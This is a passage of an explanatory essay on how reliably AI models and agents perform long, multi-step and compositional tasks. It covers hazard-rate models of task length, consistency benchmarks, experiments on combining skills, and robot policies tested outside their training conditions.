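A small failure rate also matters more when a task has many steps and all of them must succeed. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, all n steps succeed with probability p^n. At 99% per step, the chance of completing a hundred steps is only 37%, while at 99.9% it is 90%. When failures are rare, p^n is close to e^(−n(1 − p)), so the chance of success depends approximately on the expected number of failures, n(1 − p). Making the task ten times longer therefore cancels a tenfold reduction in the failure rate per step, and the chance of completing a thousand steps at 99.9% is again 37%.

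Short tests are a poor basis for judging how systems perform on long tasks. Suppose a tester tries two systems on a hundred single steps, and one succeeds 99% of the time and the other 99.9%. The weaker system has a 37% chance of a perfect score, so it may well look as good as the stronger one. Yet on a task of a hundred steps, the weaker system usually fails and the stronger one usually succeeds.

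By the rule of three, a tester needs about 2,840 single steps without a failure to show that a system can do a hundred-step task at least 90% of the time. Running the whole task 29 times without a failure takes almost the same amount of work, 2,900 steps, but doesn't assume that the steps are independent.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, turned the chain formula into a model of task length. He assumed that an agent has a constant *hazard rate*, meaning that its chance of failing during the next minute of the task, if it has not failed yet, is always the same. Minutes here are the time a human expert would need. The probability of success on a task of length t is then

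S(t) = e^(−λt)

where λ is the hazard rate. This is the law of radioactive decay, and it gives each agent a half-life, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, calls this length the agent's 50% *time horizon*. The horizon for any other success rate follows by setting S(t) equal to that rate and solving for t. For 80%, it is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times the 50% horizon.

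Requiring a higher success rate makes the horizon much shorter. An agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours would have an 80% horizon of about two and a half hours, a 99% horizon of seven minutes and a 99.9% horizon of 42 seconds. So if the model is right, an agent can do a day's work half the time and still be too unreliable to trust with a ten-minute job where mistakes have serious consequences.

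Ord fitted the model to METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent at the time, METR had measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the model's 0.32, given the noise in the data. He took the fit as indirect evidence that the tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can fail the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

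### When the steps are not independent

The independence assumption is most likely to fail when an agent can recover from its mistakes. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of its steps, but notices and repairs nine in ten of them, effectively fails on 0.1% of steps, so it completes 90% of hundred-step tasks instead of 37%. A programmer who runs the tests after every change works this way, and so does a coding agent that can run the tests.

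Failures may also cluster. Suppose again that 1% of all steps go wrong, and that each task has a hundred steps. If the agent fails every step in 1% of tasks and no steps in the rest, 99% of tasks succeed. If every task contains exactly one bad step, none succeeds. A 1% per-step failure rate is therefore compatible with any task success rate from 0% to 99%, and the chain formula's 37% holds only if the failures are scattered at random.

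Ord noticed that people didn't fit his model. In METR's data, humans succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and still more than 20% of the time at twelve hours, far more than a constant hazard would predict. They may have been better at correcting their errors. Or, as he pointed out, the data may have combined people of different ability, with the stronger ones accounting for most of the success on long tasks.

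In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis for AI agents too. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* accepted a reanalysis of METR's data that used a curve with one more parameter, k, which lets the hazard change during a task. A constant hazard corresponds to k = 1. The estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for agents, and the estimate for humans was about 0.37. These values would mean that the longer an agent or a human has gone without failing, the less likely they are to fail in the next minute.

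This raises predicted success on very long tasks and lowers it on short ones. With k at 0.6, the agent with an eight-hour 50% horizon has a 99% horizon of about 25 seconds, rather than seven minutes. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than this one, but its 99% horizons are about twenty times longer. Ord calls these horizons "deeply uncertain", and at present they depend mainly on which curve the analyst chooses. They matter most to anyone who wants to use an agent unsupervised.

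Even the declining hazard may be an illusion. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of success against task length can't show how the hazard changes within a task, because tasks also differ in difficulty. For example, an agent might have a constant hazard on every task, with a half-life of one hour on the hard half of tasks and ten hours on the easy half. It would succeed at 72% of one-hour tasks, from which the simple model predicts 4% success at ten hours. Its actual success rate at ten hours would be 25%, because it would still complete half of the easy tasks. An analyst who saw only the averages would wrongly conclude that the agent's hazard falls during a task.

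Running the same task several times helps to separate these explanations. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If failures were independent, the figure would have been about 60%. Much of what looks like bad luck on a long task is therefore a lasting mismatch between that agent and that task.

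How much performance drops on longer tasks depends on the kind of work. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten open models on 396 tasks that would take a person from a few minutes to more than two hours, and gave partial credit for completed subtasks. The average score in software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A failure rate per human minute measured in one of these fields would be badly wrong for the other.

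### How consistent the models are

*Humanity's First Exam* measures consistency on tasks that don't require a long chain of steps. From repeated runs of its 544 questions, Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, for sixteen correct answers out of sixteen. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on this stricter measure. The last column of the table applies the chain formula to the single-try scores.

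| Model | One answer correct | All sixteen correct | All sixteen, if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The drop from the first column to the second is usually quoted, and it is a real problem for anyone who needs every answer to be right. But all four models did much better than they would have if their failures were independent, because the failures concentrate on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, an extreme case, got 97.9% of the questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right every time. Its result on a question almost always stays the same, so asking again is nearly useless as a check. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the same two figures are 84% and 53%, and a user who asked several times and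 compared the answers would catch many of its mistakes.

Consistency also depends on how the model is run. When the researchers had Gemini 4 Carbon reason less before answering, its sixteen-answer score on mathematical and rule-following questions fell from 97.5% to 55%. On questions about images, its score fell only from 70% to 67%. A demonstration at the highest setting is therefore weak evidence about a cheaper product that uses the same model. Refusals also count as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer 1.6% of the time, which lowered its score on the strict measure by 4.4 points.

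At least one model had already failed each question, so 86% doesn't estimate everyday consistency. There is also no human score to compare it with. All four raters were right on 86 of the 136 original questions (63%), but each rater answered only once, which is a different test from one person answering four times.

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton studied how agents perform tasks, rather than how models answer single questions. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general assistant tasks, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and they used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, changed data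 formats, made tools fail at random, and asked the agents how confident they were in their results.

From this they computed twelve metrics covering consistency, robustness to changes, predictability of failure, and harm from failures. Over two years in which accuracy rose rapidly, overall reliability improved only a little, moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents coped well with broken tools but often had trouble when someone merely reworded the request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The newest models broke customer service rules much less often, and the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

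Some of the flatness may come from the consistency measure. Each task is scored as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate over the five runs. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that improves from 20% to 80% on a task scores 0.36 both before and after, although it has become far more useful. Because an agent that fails at everything scores a perfect 1, poor consistency can be a stage on the way to mastery, and it must disappear if accuracy gets close enough to 100%.

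The results on predictability are harder to dismiss. If an agent could reliably identify the cases it was likely to get wrong, it could hand them to a person, and a 90% success rate would be enough for much more of the work. Newer models' average confidence matches their average success rate more closely than older models' did. But on GAIA, the newer models were no better at telling their own successes from their failures, and some of the most recent were worse.

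The researchers note that they used only two benchmarks and a single *harness* (the software that supplies a model's tools and controls what information it receives at each step) for each. Another harness might have given different results. The airline benchmark is also too small to establish that an agent is reliable. By the exact form of the rule of three, an agent that completed all 26 tasks could still fail at up to 11% of such tasks.

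## Experiments on composing skills in language models

The third premise requires that the skills a system has at the easy ends combine without loss. Researchers use *composition* to mean combining mastered skills or subtasks into a larger task. Language models are convenient for studying composition because anyone can easily test a model on each part of a task separately, many times, before testing it on the whole.

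### How the experiments work

Researchers first confirm that a model can do each part of a task alone. Then they combine the parts, count how often the model gets the combined task right, and compare that with the rate expected if errors on the parts were independent. If the expected rate is 90%, a score of 88% is little evidence that combining the parts is hard in itself, but a score of 60% would suggest that it is.

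Many experimenters are stricter and keep only the cases in which the model got every part right, but some of those successes are lucky. By the exact form of the rule of three, a model that solves a task three times out of three may still have a true success rate as low as 37%. The model will do worse the next time it tries the tasks it solved by luck, whether they appear alone or as part of a larger task. Experimenters can correct for this by running the selected tasks alone again and using the second score as the baseline.

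The parts of a combined task may depend on each other, as when a model needs one answer to work out the next, or they may be independent tasks in the same prompt. A drop in performance is more surprising when the parts are independent, because the model has nothing to integrate.

### Two facts in one question

Early experiments found that language models composed skills poorly. In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on questions that required combining two facts. The models often answered both parts correctly but got the combined question wrong. The researchers called the share of such failures the *compositionality gap*, and it narrowed when the models wrote out their intermediate steps. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues studied tasks with many dependent steps, such as multiplying long numbers. They concluded that models were matching patterns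 from solutions in their training data instead of learning a general procedure.

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, repeated the two-step test on newer models with 18 kinds of question. One kind asks for the birth year of the artist behind a song, so "Heartbreak Hotel" leads to Elvis Presley and then to 1935. The models saw ten solved examples before each question. When Llama 3 3B, a small model, got every separate step right, it still got the combined question wrong between 20% and 100% of the time, depending on the kind of question. Across the 18 kinds, how often it answered the steps correctly was uncorrelated with how often it also got the combined question right.

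Larger models did better, up to a point. On four of the tasks, the gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest, with no improvement between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Reasoning in writing before answering seemed to help more, at least for OpenAI's models. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o but 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation. For DeepSeek's models, it was 41% without written reasoning and 31% with it. We would expect this if part of the difficulty lies in doing both steps in a single pass through the network, because a model that has already written down "Elvis Presley" only has to recall his birth year.

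Khandelwal and Pavlick also looked inside the small model at cases it got right. When it gave the Spanish for the opposite of an English word, they detected the English opposite in its intermediate layers before the Spanish answer appeared. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no sign of the director. It had apparently learnt to go straight from the film to the year. The route it took was only weakly related to its accuracy, so a correct answer to a compound question doesn't show that the model combined anything. A direct route is also unlikely to exist for a combination that never came up in training.

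### Examples of the parts, and of the whole

In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that language models often got worse at combining two unfamiliar operations when they were given more examples of each one alone. They gave 12 open models, mostly from 2023, prompts in which arbitrary symbols stood for simple operations. An asterisk might mean "replace each word with its opposite" and a hash sign "swap the words", so that "Rich Humble" with both symbols becomes "Proud Poor". Each prompt contained some examples of each operation alone and usually a few of the two together.

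Adding examples of the two operations combined raised accuracy. But increasing the number of examples of each single operation from 2 to 30 lowered Llama-13B's accuracy by 7.5%, and most other models also did worse. The models often carried out only one operation on questions that called for both, and did so more often as the prompt included more examples of that operation. Even examples that showed the intermediate step didn't reliably help, because the models failed to match the single operations to the right steps.

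Training can remove this confusion, at least in small models. In *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on a modular arithmetic problem. One part raises a number a to a power x and keeps the remainder after division by 59. The other part does the same with a number b, and the combined task raises b to the power a^x before taking the remainder. One group of models saw examples of both parts and then of the combined task in each training sequence. The other group saw the same kinds of examples, but never the parts and the combined task in the same sequence.

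Lee and colleagues then tested pairs of a and b that hadn't occurred together in training. The first group made far fewer errors than the second on the first combined question, before seeing any combined example for that pair, and remained more accurate afterwards. To check that these models were using the parts, the researchers showed them examples for one pair and then asked about another. Models that had trained on short runs of combined examples failed completely. So the models had learnt to compose, but from sequences in which composition regularly followed the parts.

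### Ten questions in one prompt

Side-by-side tasks ought to be the easy case, because a person with plenty of time would do about as well on ten unrelated questions as on each one alone. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same is true of seven open models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. For each model, they selected questions it had solved alone in all three attempts and put them unchanged into prompts in groups of 3, 6, 10 or 20. They used fresh runs for the baseline.

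Every model was less accurate on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when the questions were grouped. Claude Opus 5's accuracy per question fell by about 7 percentage points in groups of ten, and some of the smaller models lost much more. These losses were larger than the models' error rates on single questions would predict. A 7-point drop can matter a good deal to someone who needs all ten answers to be right. If accuracy per question falls from 99% to 92%, the chance of getting all ten right falls from 90% to 43%, assuming independent failures.

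The prompts weren't too long for the models. Most responses used less than a quarter of the available space. What changed was how much the models reasoned. Li and colleagues labelled the questions so that they could count how many *tokens*, the word fragments that models read and write, an open model spent on each. The amount followed an approximate power law:

reasoning per question in a group of k ÷ reasoning on that question alone ≈ k^m

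The median m across all models and question sets was −0.54. At that value, a question in a group of ten would get about 29% of the reasoning it got alone, and one in a group of twenty about 20%. Nobody had told the models to shorten their reasoning. Li and colleagues call this an implicit thinking budget, and they don't yet know what causes it.

Grouping shortened the reasoning on long and short questions by roughly the same proportion, but the same cut can leave enough tokens for one question and too few for another. Suppose a model spends 2,000 tokens on one question when it needs only 500, and 8,000 on another when it needs 4,000. In a group of ten, the first gets 580 tokens, which is still enough, but the second gets only 2,320. The results fit this explanation, since accuracy fell most on questions that took long reasoning when asked alone. To test it, the researchers gave open models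 single questions and cut off their reasoning at the length it would have had in a group. Accuracy fell in the same pattern, and by even more, perhaps because the models couldn't plan for the cutoff.

The questions that a model failed when they were grouped with others were mostly the same across group sizes. After correction for noise, the correlation was 0.81 within a model but only 0.24 between models. So a developer can measure which questions are fragile for a particular model, but the list will not reliably predict which ones are fragile for the next model.

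The effect is much weaker, and sometimes reversed, on questions that need little reasoning. The table gives results for whole sets of questions, without selecting for three successes. The average column covers six to eight models, and changes are in percentage points.

| Set of questions | Tokens per question alone | Average change in groups of six | Change for Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 5,802 | −10.5 | −4.0 |
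| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 3,329 | −5.7 | −1.5 |
| Integrals | 2,416 | −2.5 | −1.0 |
| MMLU-Redux (academic subjects) | 1,188 | −7.5 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 952 | −2.3 | +0.1 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 503 | +2.4 | +0.8 |
| OneWordQA (simple facts) | 349 | +1.9 | +0.1 |

The gains in the last two rows probably came from less overthinking. The pattern isn't perfect, since models wrote at length about the integrals but lost little when they wrote less. Qwen3.8 27B, the newest open model in the group, lost much less than average. Its reasoning shrank more slowly. At its median m of −0.15, each question in a group of ten would get 71% of its usual reasoning.

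Claude Opus 5 lost only 0.9 points on unselected GPQA-Diamond questions in groups of six. The smaller groups account for some of the difference from the 7-point loss, and selection probably accounts for some too. Accuracy on a question that a model always gets right alone cannot improve in a group, whereas accuracy on one that it sometimes gets wrong may rise and offset a loss elsewhere. The 7-point loss is the relevant figure for the third premise, which concerns whether a model keeps what it has mastered, while the 0.9-point loss is closer to what an ordinary user would notice.

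The loss is also avoidable. Li and colleagues put fragile questions in small groups or alone and the rest in large groups, which cut the models' total output by 43% with no loss of accuracy on average. That figure leaves out AIME, a set of hard competition problems on which accuracy fell for nearly every question even in groups of three. The questions in each group were also all of one kind and did not depend on each other, whereas an office worker's requests to an assistant are usually more mixed.

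### Longer jobs for agents

Agents have a harder problem than models answering a list of questions, because each step changes the situation for the next. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduced HORIZON, a benchmark whose families of tasks grow longer in a controlled way. It covers web browsing, operating-system commands, database queries and a simulated pair of robot arms. The researchers lengthened tasks by inserting steps that even a perfect agent couldn't skip, or by joining several short tasks into one. They collected 3,132 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, both released in 2025.

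In every domain, success rates fell as tasks got longer, with a sharp drop that came very early for web tasks and later for operating-system and database tasks. In the robot simulation, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 41%, 26% and 7% on progressively longer ones, and Claude's fell from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%. If each extension had added one more subtask as easy as the first, and errors had been independent, GPT-5-mini's success rate would have fallen only to 86%, 79% and 74%.

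The robot figures are an extreme case because the model wrote its entire plan before the simulator carried it out, so it could not notice a dropped block and pick it up again. There were also only 135 robot runs. For the web and operating-system families, Wang and colleagues started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a baseline run, which may have included some lucky successes and exaggerated the first drop. Still, a loss this large is hard to explain by lucky successes in the selection.

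To find out why runs failed, the researchers had a language model sort the 1,995 failures into seven categories. The model had agreed well with a human expert on a trial set of 40. Planning errors, such as doing subtasks in the wrong order, were the most common category for both agents, at 65% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 47% of Claude's. GPT-5-mini's second most common category was limited memory, at 18%. Claude's was trouble with its environment, such as not noticing that a command had failed, at 33%.

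Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer. That may well be true, but they break the failures down by domain and agent rather than by length, so their counts show that planning was the main weakness in these tasks but not whether its share grew. They also have a category for early mistakes that build up over a run, the usual explanation for trouble with long tasks. It accounted for 0.1% of failures in the operating-system tasks and none elsewhere. However, the categories overlap, and a bad early plan that ruined everything after it could easily have been counted as a planning error.

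### Does practice on the parts teach the whole?

If models combine skills badly, developers can try to train them to do better. Much of the recent work uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Practice on single skills is easier to organise than practice on every combination, so it matters a good deal whether single-skill practice is enough to teach models to combine skills.

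In mathematics, models that succeed at separate skills often fail at problems that combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) describes models that trained on pairs of skills separately, with no problems that needed both. They often got more than 69% of the problems right on each skill, but in almost all cases they failed to generalise to problems that required the two together. Some transfer occurred when the skills were conceptually close and the model had practised both enough.

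Models solve longer combinations of problems much better after practice on short ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined problems in pairs, so that a model had to solve the first to get a value it needed in the second, and then tested models on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters got 69% of these chains right after training that included pairs, compared with 40% after training without them. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78% and 58%.

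In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used the Countdown numbers game, in which a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, to study how models learn to combine skills. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had trained on and build expressions with unfamiliar structures. They learnt balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c + d) before deeply nested ones. Their performance remained fragile on expressions with the nesting on the right, such as a − (b ÷ (c + d)). This might be because a model that writes from left to right has to commit to a before working out the rest. So two combinations of the same depth can differ in difficulty because of how their parts fit together.

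Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach composition to a model that hasn't already learned it. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Lifan Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to compose skills it already has. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a less encouraging result on chains of algebra problems, in which each answer feeds into the next. After some models had studied worked examples of two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended their skill to chains of three to five parts. Models that had studied only single problems didn't improve on the chains at all, although they could solve every part.

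These findings may be compatible, because reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reinforce. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each problem. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, it will have no successes on about 98% of the problems and will learn nothing from them. At one success in five attempts, that share falls to about 3%. A model that already composes skills occasionally can therefore improve quickly, and a handful of worked examples may be enough to get another model to that stage.

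*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improved the single skills, but training on single skills may not be sufficient for combined tasks. This is a problem for the argument from the ends, which assumes that single skills transfer to combined tasks. Developers can still benefit from the stronger transfer in the other direction by choosing to train on combined tasks.

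There is also a theoretical reason to expect some composition without direct training. In 2023 Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal modelled each piece of text as drawing on a random handful of skills. A thousand skills can form about eight trillion different groups of five, far more than the passages in a training set could cover. They argued that as a model gets better at predicting text, it still becomes more competent at groups of skills as well as single ones, because otherwise it couldn't predict so many mixed passages well. This helps explain why language models can handle so many everyday combinations they have never seen. But because the argument concerns averages over random mixtures, it gives little assurance about any particular combination that people seldom write about.

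### Giving each call a familiar problem

Another approach changes the model's input rather than its skills. At each step, a typical harness puts everything an agent has done so far back into its prompt. A long job soon produces prompts unlike those the model trained on, even if the next step is simple. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, studied a harness called a Recursive Language Model, which keeps the long input outside the prompt, as a variable in a program. The model writes code that cuts the input into pieces, sends each piece to a new call of the model with a short question, and combines the replies. Each call gets a problem of a familiar size and kind, even though the whole job may be new.

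Suppose a model must count the complaints about late delivery in 50,000 customer messages. If it reads them all in one prompt, it has to keep its place and its count over a very long text. In the recursive harness, it can write a loop that passes fifty messages at a time to a model call, which identifies the complaints, and then adds up the results in code. The same loop would handle 500,000 messages, but would take longer to run.

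Zhang and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, with reinforcement learning on short versions of six tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. In the recursive harness, its scores on the long versions closely followed its scores on the short ones during training. Without a harness, the model often did better on the short versions during training but improved less on the long ones. On tasks that a short program can solve at any length, a simpler harness that only let the model write and run code also generalised well. On tasks that require reading and judging each piece, good generalisation depended on the recursive harness's fresh calls.

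The learnt strategies also carried over to new subjects when the structure of the task stayed the same. After training to find texts with a similar writing style, the model got better at finding analogous mathematics problems. This is a success for composition, because the model reused a way of dividing up the work that it had learnt on one kind of material, and relied on skills it already had to handle each piece.

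On eight messier benchmarks that didn't share the structure of the training tasks, the gains were smaller. Training on the short tasks raised Qwen3-30B's average score in the recursive harness from 15.3 to 22.3, but the same model had scored 22.6 with no harness and no extra training. Before this training, a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 30.5 without the harness and 46.1 with it. The training added only 2.4 points.

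The researchers achieved a larger gain, to 58.5, by giving Qwen3.8-27B more help. They had Claude Opus 5.5 study separate examples from each benchmark, work out how to divide up its tasks, and build easier practice tasks that called for the same method. They then trained Qwen3.8-27B on successful solutions to the practice tasks. This is an efficient way to train a model, but much of the knowledge of how to divide the work came from outside the model.

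Zhang and colleagues also tested composition directly in the resulting model, RLM-27B. They picked 87 tasks that it solved 97.5% of the time alone and set them in random sequences of four, in which each correct answer unlocked the next task. The model completed only 55% of the sequences. If its errors were independent, it would have completed about 90%, or more, since the rules allowed two attempts at each task. The 97.5% figure was probably a little high because they chose the tasks by their scores, but that bias is far too small to explain the gap.

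They then trained the model to solve one task and hand the rest of the sequence to a fresh copy of the harness, which would do the same. Its success rate rose to 77.5%. A hint to work this way had lowered it to 47%, so having the right tools and being told to use them weren't enough. The same training lowered the original Qwen3.8-27B's success on full sequences from 19% to 10%. That model had solved only 58% of the 87 tasks individually, and better organisation didn't make up for the tasks it hadn't mastered.

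### When composition works

Letting a model handle each part separately is the most promising condition for composition, and often the easiest to arrange. Written intermediate steps, smaller groups of questions and fresh calls each improved results, and all let a model handle a part more nearly as it would alone. A user can often do this without retraining, by splitting a request into several. It works only if the model is already reliable on the parts, and the model combines them better if it has practised some combinations, even short ones. The third premise is often a fair approximation when these conditions hold, but when they don't, a perfect record on the parts can be badly misleading.

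A further condition, which these experiments mostly take for granted, is that someone knows what the parts are. Researchers can confirm that a model does each part alone because they chose the parts and built the larger task from them. Much ordinary work doesn't come with a list of parts. For example, a lawyer who advises a firm on whether to settle needs to find precedents and estimate damages, and a model may do both very well. But the advice also depends on how a weak witness changes the other side's willingness to negotiate, which a test of those two skills wouldn't measure. The planning errors in HORIZON suggest that agents have trouble dividing up work even when its parts are known.

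## Robots outside the conditions they were trained in

Robots do well at two different kinds of work. In a factory cell, an arm lifts the same part from the same fixture thousands of times a day, and engineers have arranged everything within its reach to suit it. On a stage or a running track, a humanoid robot performs movements it has rehearsed. Ordinary manual work falls between these two. Examples include clearing a kitchen table, making a bed or finding the right bracket in a workshop drawer.

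The robot arm always handles the same objects and the dancing robot handles none, so neither has to find an unfamiliar object in an unfamiliar place and grip it correctly. Fences and stages also keep people out of their way. Their success therefore doesn't show that a robot that could both handle objects and control its whole body would be able to tidy a house. The robotics company Physical Intelligence wrote in *π0.5* (2025) that the biggest challenge in its field is not agility but doing "even a simple task in a new setting or with new objects".

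Moravec's paradox explains part of this pattern, because it implies that chores are much harder for machines than they look to people. It doesn't explain why robots can now run and dance, since those are also old bodily skills that people perform without much thought. The difference is probably how easily a robot can practise. A simulator can model a robot's body and a floor quite accurately. The humanoid robot company Figure trained a movement controller entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 parallel environments with randomly varied conditions, according to its *Introducing Helix 02*. It is much harder to simulate how a duvet bunches up, or everything people might leave on a kitchen counter.

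### How a robot learns a chore

A robot's *policy* is the program that turns its camera images into movements. Many recent general-purpose policies are *vision-language-action models*, which take images and a written instruction and output commands for the robot's joints. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence built one.

They started with a model that had already learnt from web data to relate pictures to text. People then operated robots to do various tasks while the system recorded the camera images, joint positions and operators' movements. Annotators labelled the recordings with instructions such as "clean the kitchen". Training adjusted the model so that, given the images, joint positions and instruction at any moment, it assigned a high probability to whatever the operator did next. This is *imitation learning*, which trains the model to reproduce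 what people did and doesn't directly reward it for completing the task.

When π0.5 runs, it first writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces movements for that subtask:

P(subtask, movements | images, task) = P(subtask | images, task) × P(movements | images, subtask)

The movements come in short bursts. A successor, π0.7, generates 50 commands at a time, which is one second of movement on most of its robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, and the model then generates a new burst from new images. The robot therefore has a chance to correct a slip, unlike the simulated arms in HORIZON, which followed a plan written in advance. But a slip can leave the arm in a position that no operator put it in. The recordings are of little help there, and errors can build up.

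Only a small part of the training data showed the robots and chores that Black and colleagues wanted to test. They had about 400 hours of recordings of wheeled robots doing household tasks in about 100 homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, such as other kinds of robot, laboratory tasks and captioned web images.

The object, its position, the lighting, the wording of the instruction, the room or the length of the job may differ between training and use. A person would hardly notice some of these changes, but moving a camera by ten centimetres changes almost every pixel a robot's policy receives, as well as which arm movement will reach a given point in the image.

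### Changing one thing at a time

LIBERO is a standard set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects. *See What Matters* (2026) describes scores on it as highly saturated, meaning the leading models have almost no room left to improve. In October 2025, two groups of researchers altered the benchmark to test how much those scores showed about the models' abilities.

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) tested three models that had succeeded more than 90% of the time on the original tasks. Their success rates nearly collapsed when the researchers moved the objects or slightly changed the task, even when the new task consisted of components from the training set. In one group of tasks with moved objects, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time, while OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded. We would expect results like these from models that had largely memorised a movement for each scene. The original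 scores did not reveal this weakness or the difference between π0.5 and the other two models.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) is larger, with 10,030 tasks, and covers seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates for OpenVLA, its later variant OpenVLA-OFT, and MCF-Proto, a model that *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* introduced in May 2026.

| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | MCF-Proto |
|---|---|---|---|
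| Lighting | 8.1% | 88.7% | 98.3% |
| Background | 34.8% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Camera noise | 15.2% | 75.8% | 84.0% |
| Layout of objects | 28.5% | 74.2% | 82.1% |
| Wording of instruction | 23.0% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Camera position | 0.8% | 56.4% | 69.7% |
| Robot's starting pose | 3.5% | 31.9% | 66.0% |

The two later models have the most trouble with the last two rows. New lighting changes how a scene looks, but the arm can still make the same movement. If the camera moves or the arm starts from a different pose, the model has to produce different commands to reach the same cup. MCF-Proto did better here partly because it describes movements relative to what the robot is looking at rather than in one fixed set of coordinates.

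These weaknesses can disappear quickly. In October 2026, *ΔWAM* (2026) reported 96.2% success with changed starting poses, 6.5 percentage points above the best competing model and two points below its own score with nothing changed. A year earlier, the same kind of change had made OpenVLA-OFT fail about two times in three. That failure was therefore not a lasting limit of robot learning, at least for simulated robots.

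But a real home changes many of these things at once. If the losses multiplied, a model with MCF-Proto's scores would succeed about 35% of the time when the lighting, background, layout, camera position and starting pose were all new. The true figure could be higher if the model fails on the same hard tasks whatever changes, or lower if it copes with each change alone but not with several together. Researchers can't tell which from scores for single changes, so they have to test robots in homes.

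### Unfamiliar homes

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data. The robots put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, and many of these tasks took two to five minutes. The team averaged scores over ten trials of each task in each home and reported that the robots succeeded consistently. The team gave partial credit, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink scored about 50%. With only ten trials, even ten complete successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

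Their experiment on training data is more informative. They trained versions of the model on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, keeping the number of different examples the same so that only the variety of locations changed. They tested each version in mock homes that were new to it. Performance generally rose with the number of locations, and the version with 104 did about as well as a control model trained on data from the test homes.

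This is good evidence that varied training data can make up for a robot never having seen a particular room. But the robot's skill in a new kitchen depended heavily on data from outside kitchens. When the researchers left out the data from other robots, laboratory tasks and the web, performance fell sharply, even for a model that had trained in the test homes.

When developers test their own robots, small biases can make the results look better. For example, an evaluator who knows which policy is running might place the cup slightly closer to the gripper. The Toyota Research Institute guarded against this in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), which used blind, randomised trials on real robots and in simulation to compare policies trained on many tasks with policies trained on one. Training on many tasks made the policies more successful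 and more robust, and let them learn complex new tasks from a fraction of the data. These results support training on varied tasks, but a policy can outperform a single-task policy and still be unreliable.

Physical Intelligence tested a wider range of unfamiliar conditions in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) report in *π0.7* success rates often above 90% on tasks the model had seen, and between 60% and 80% on unseen tasks or on familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot. They also gave the robot sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to it, and it followed a high proportion of them.

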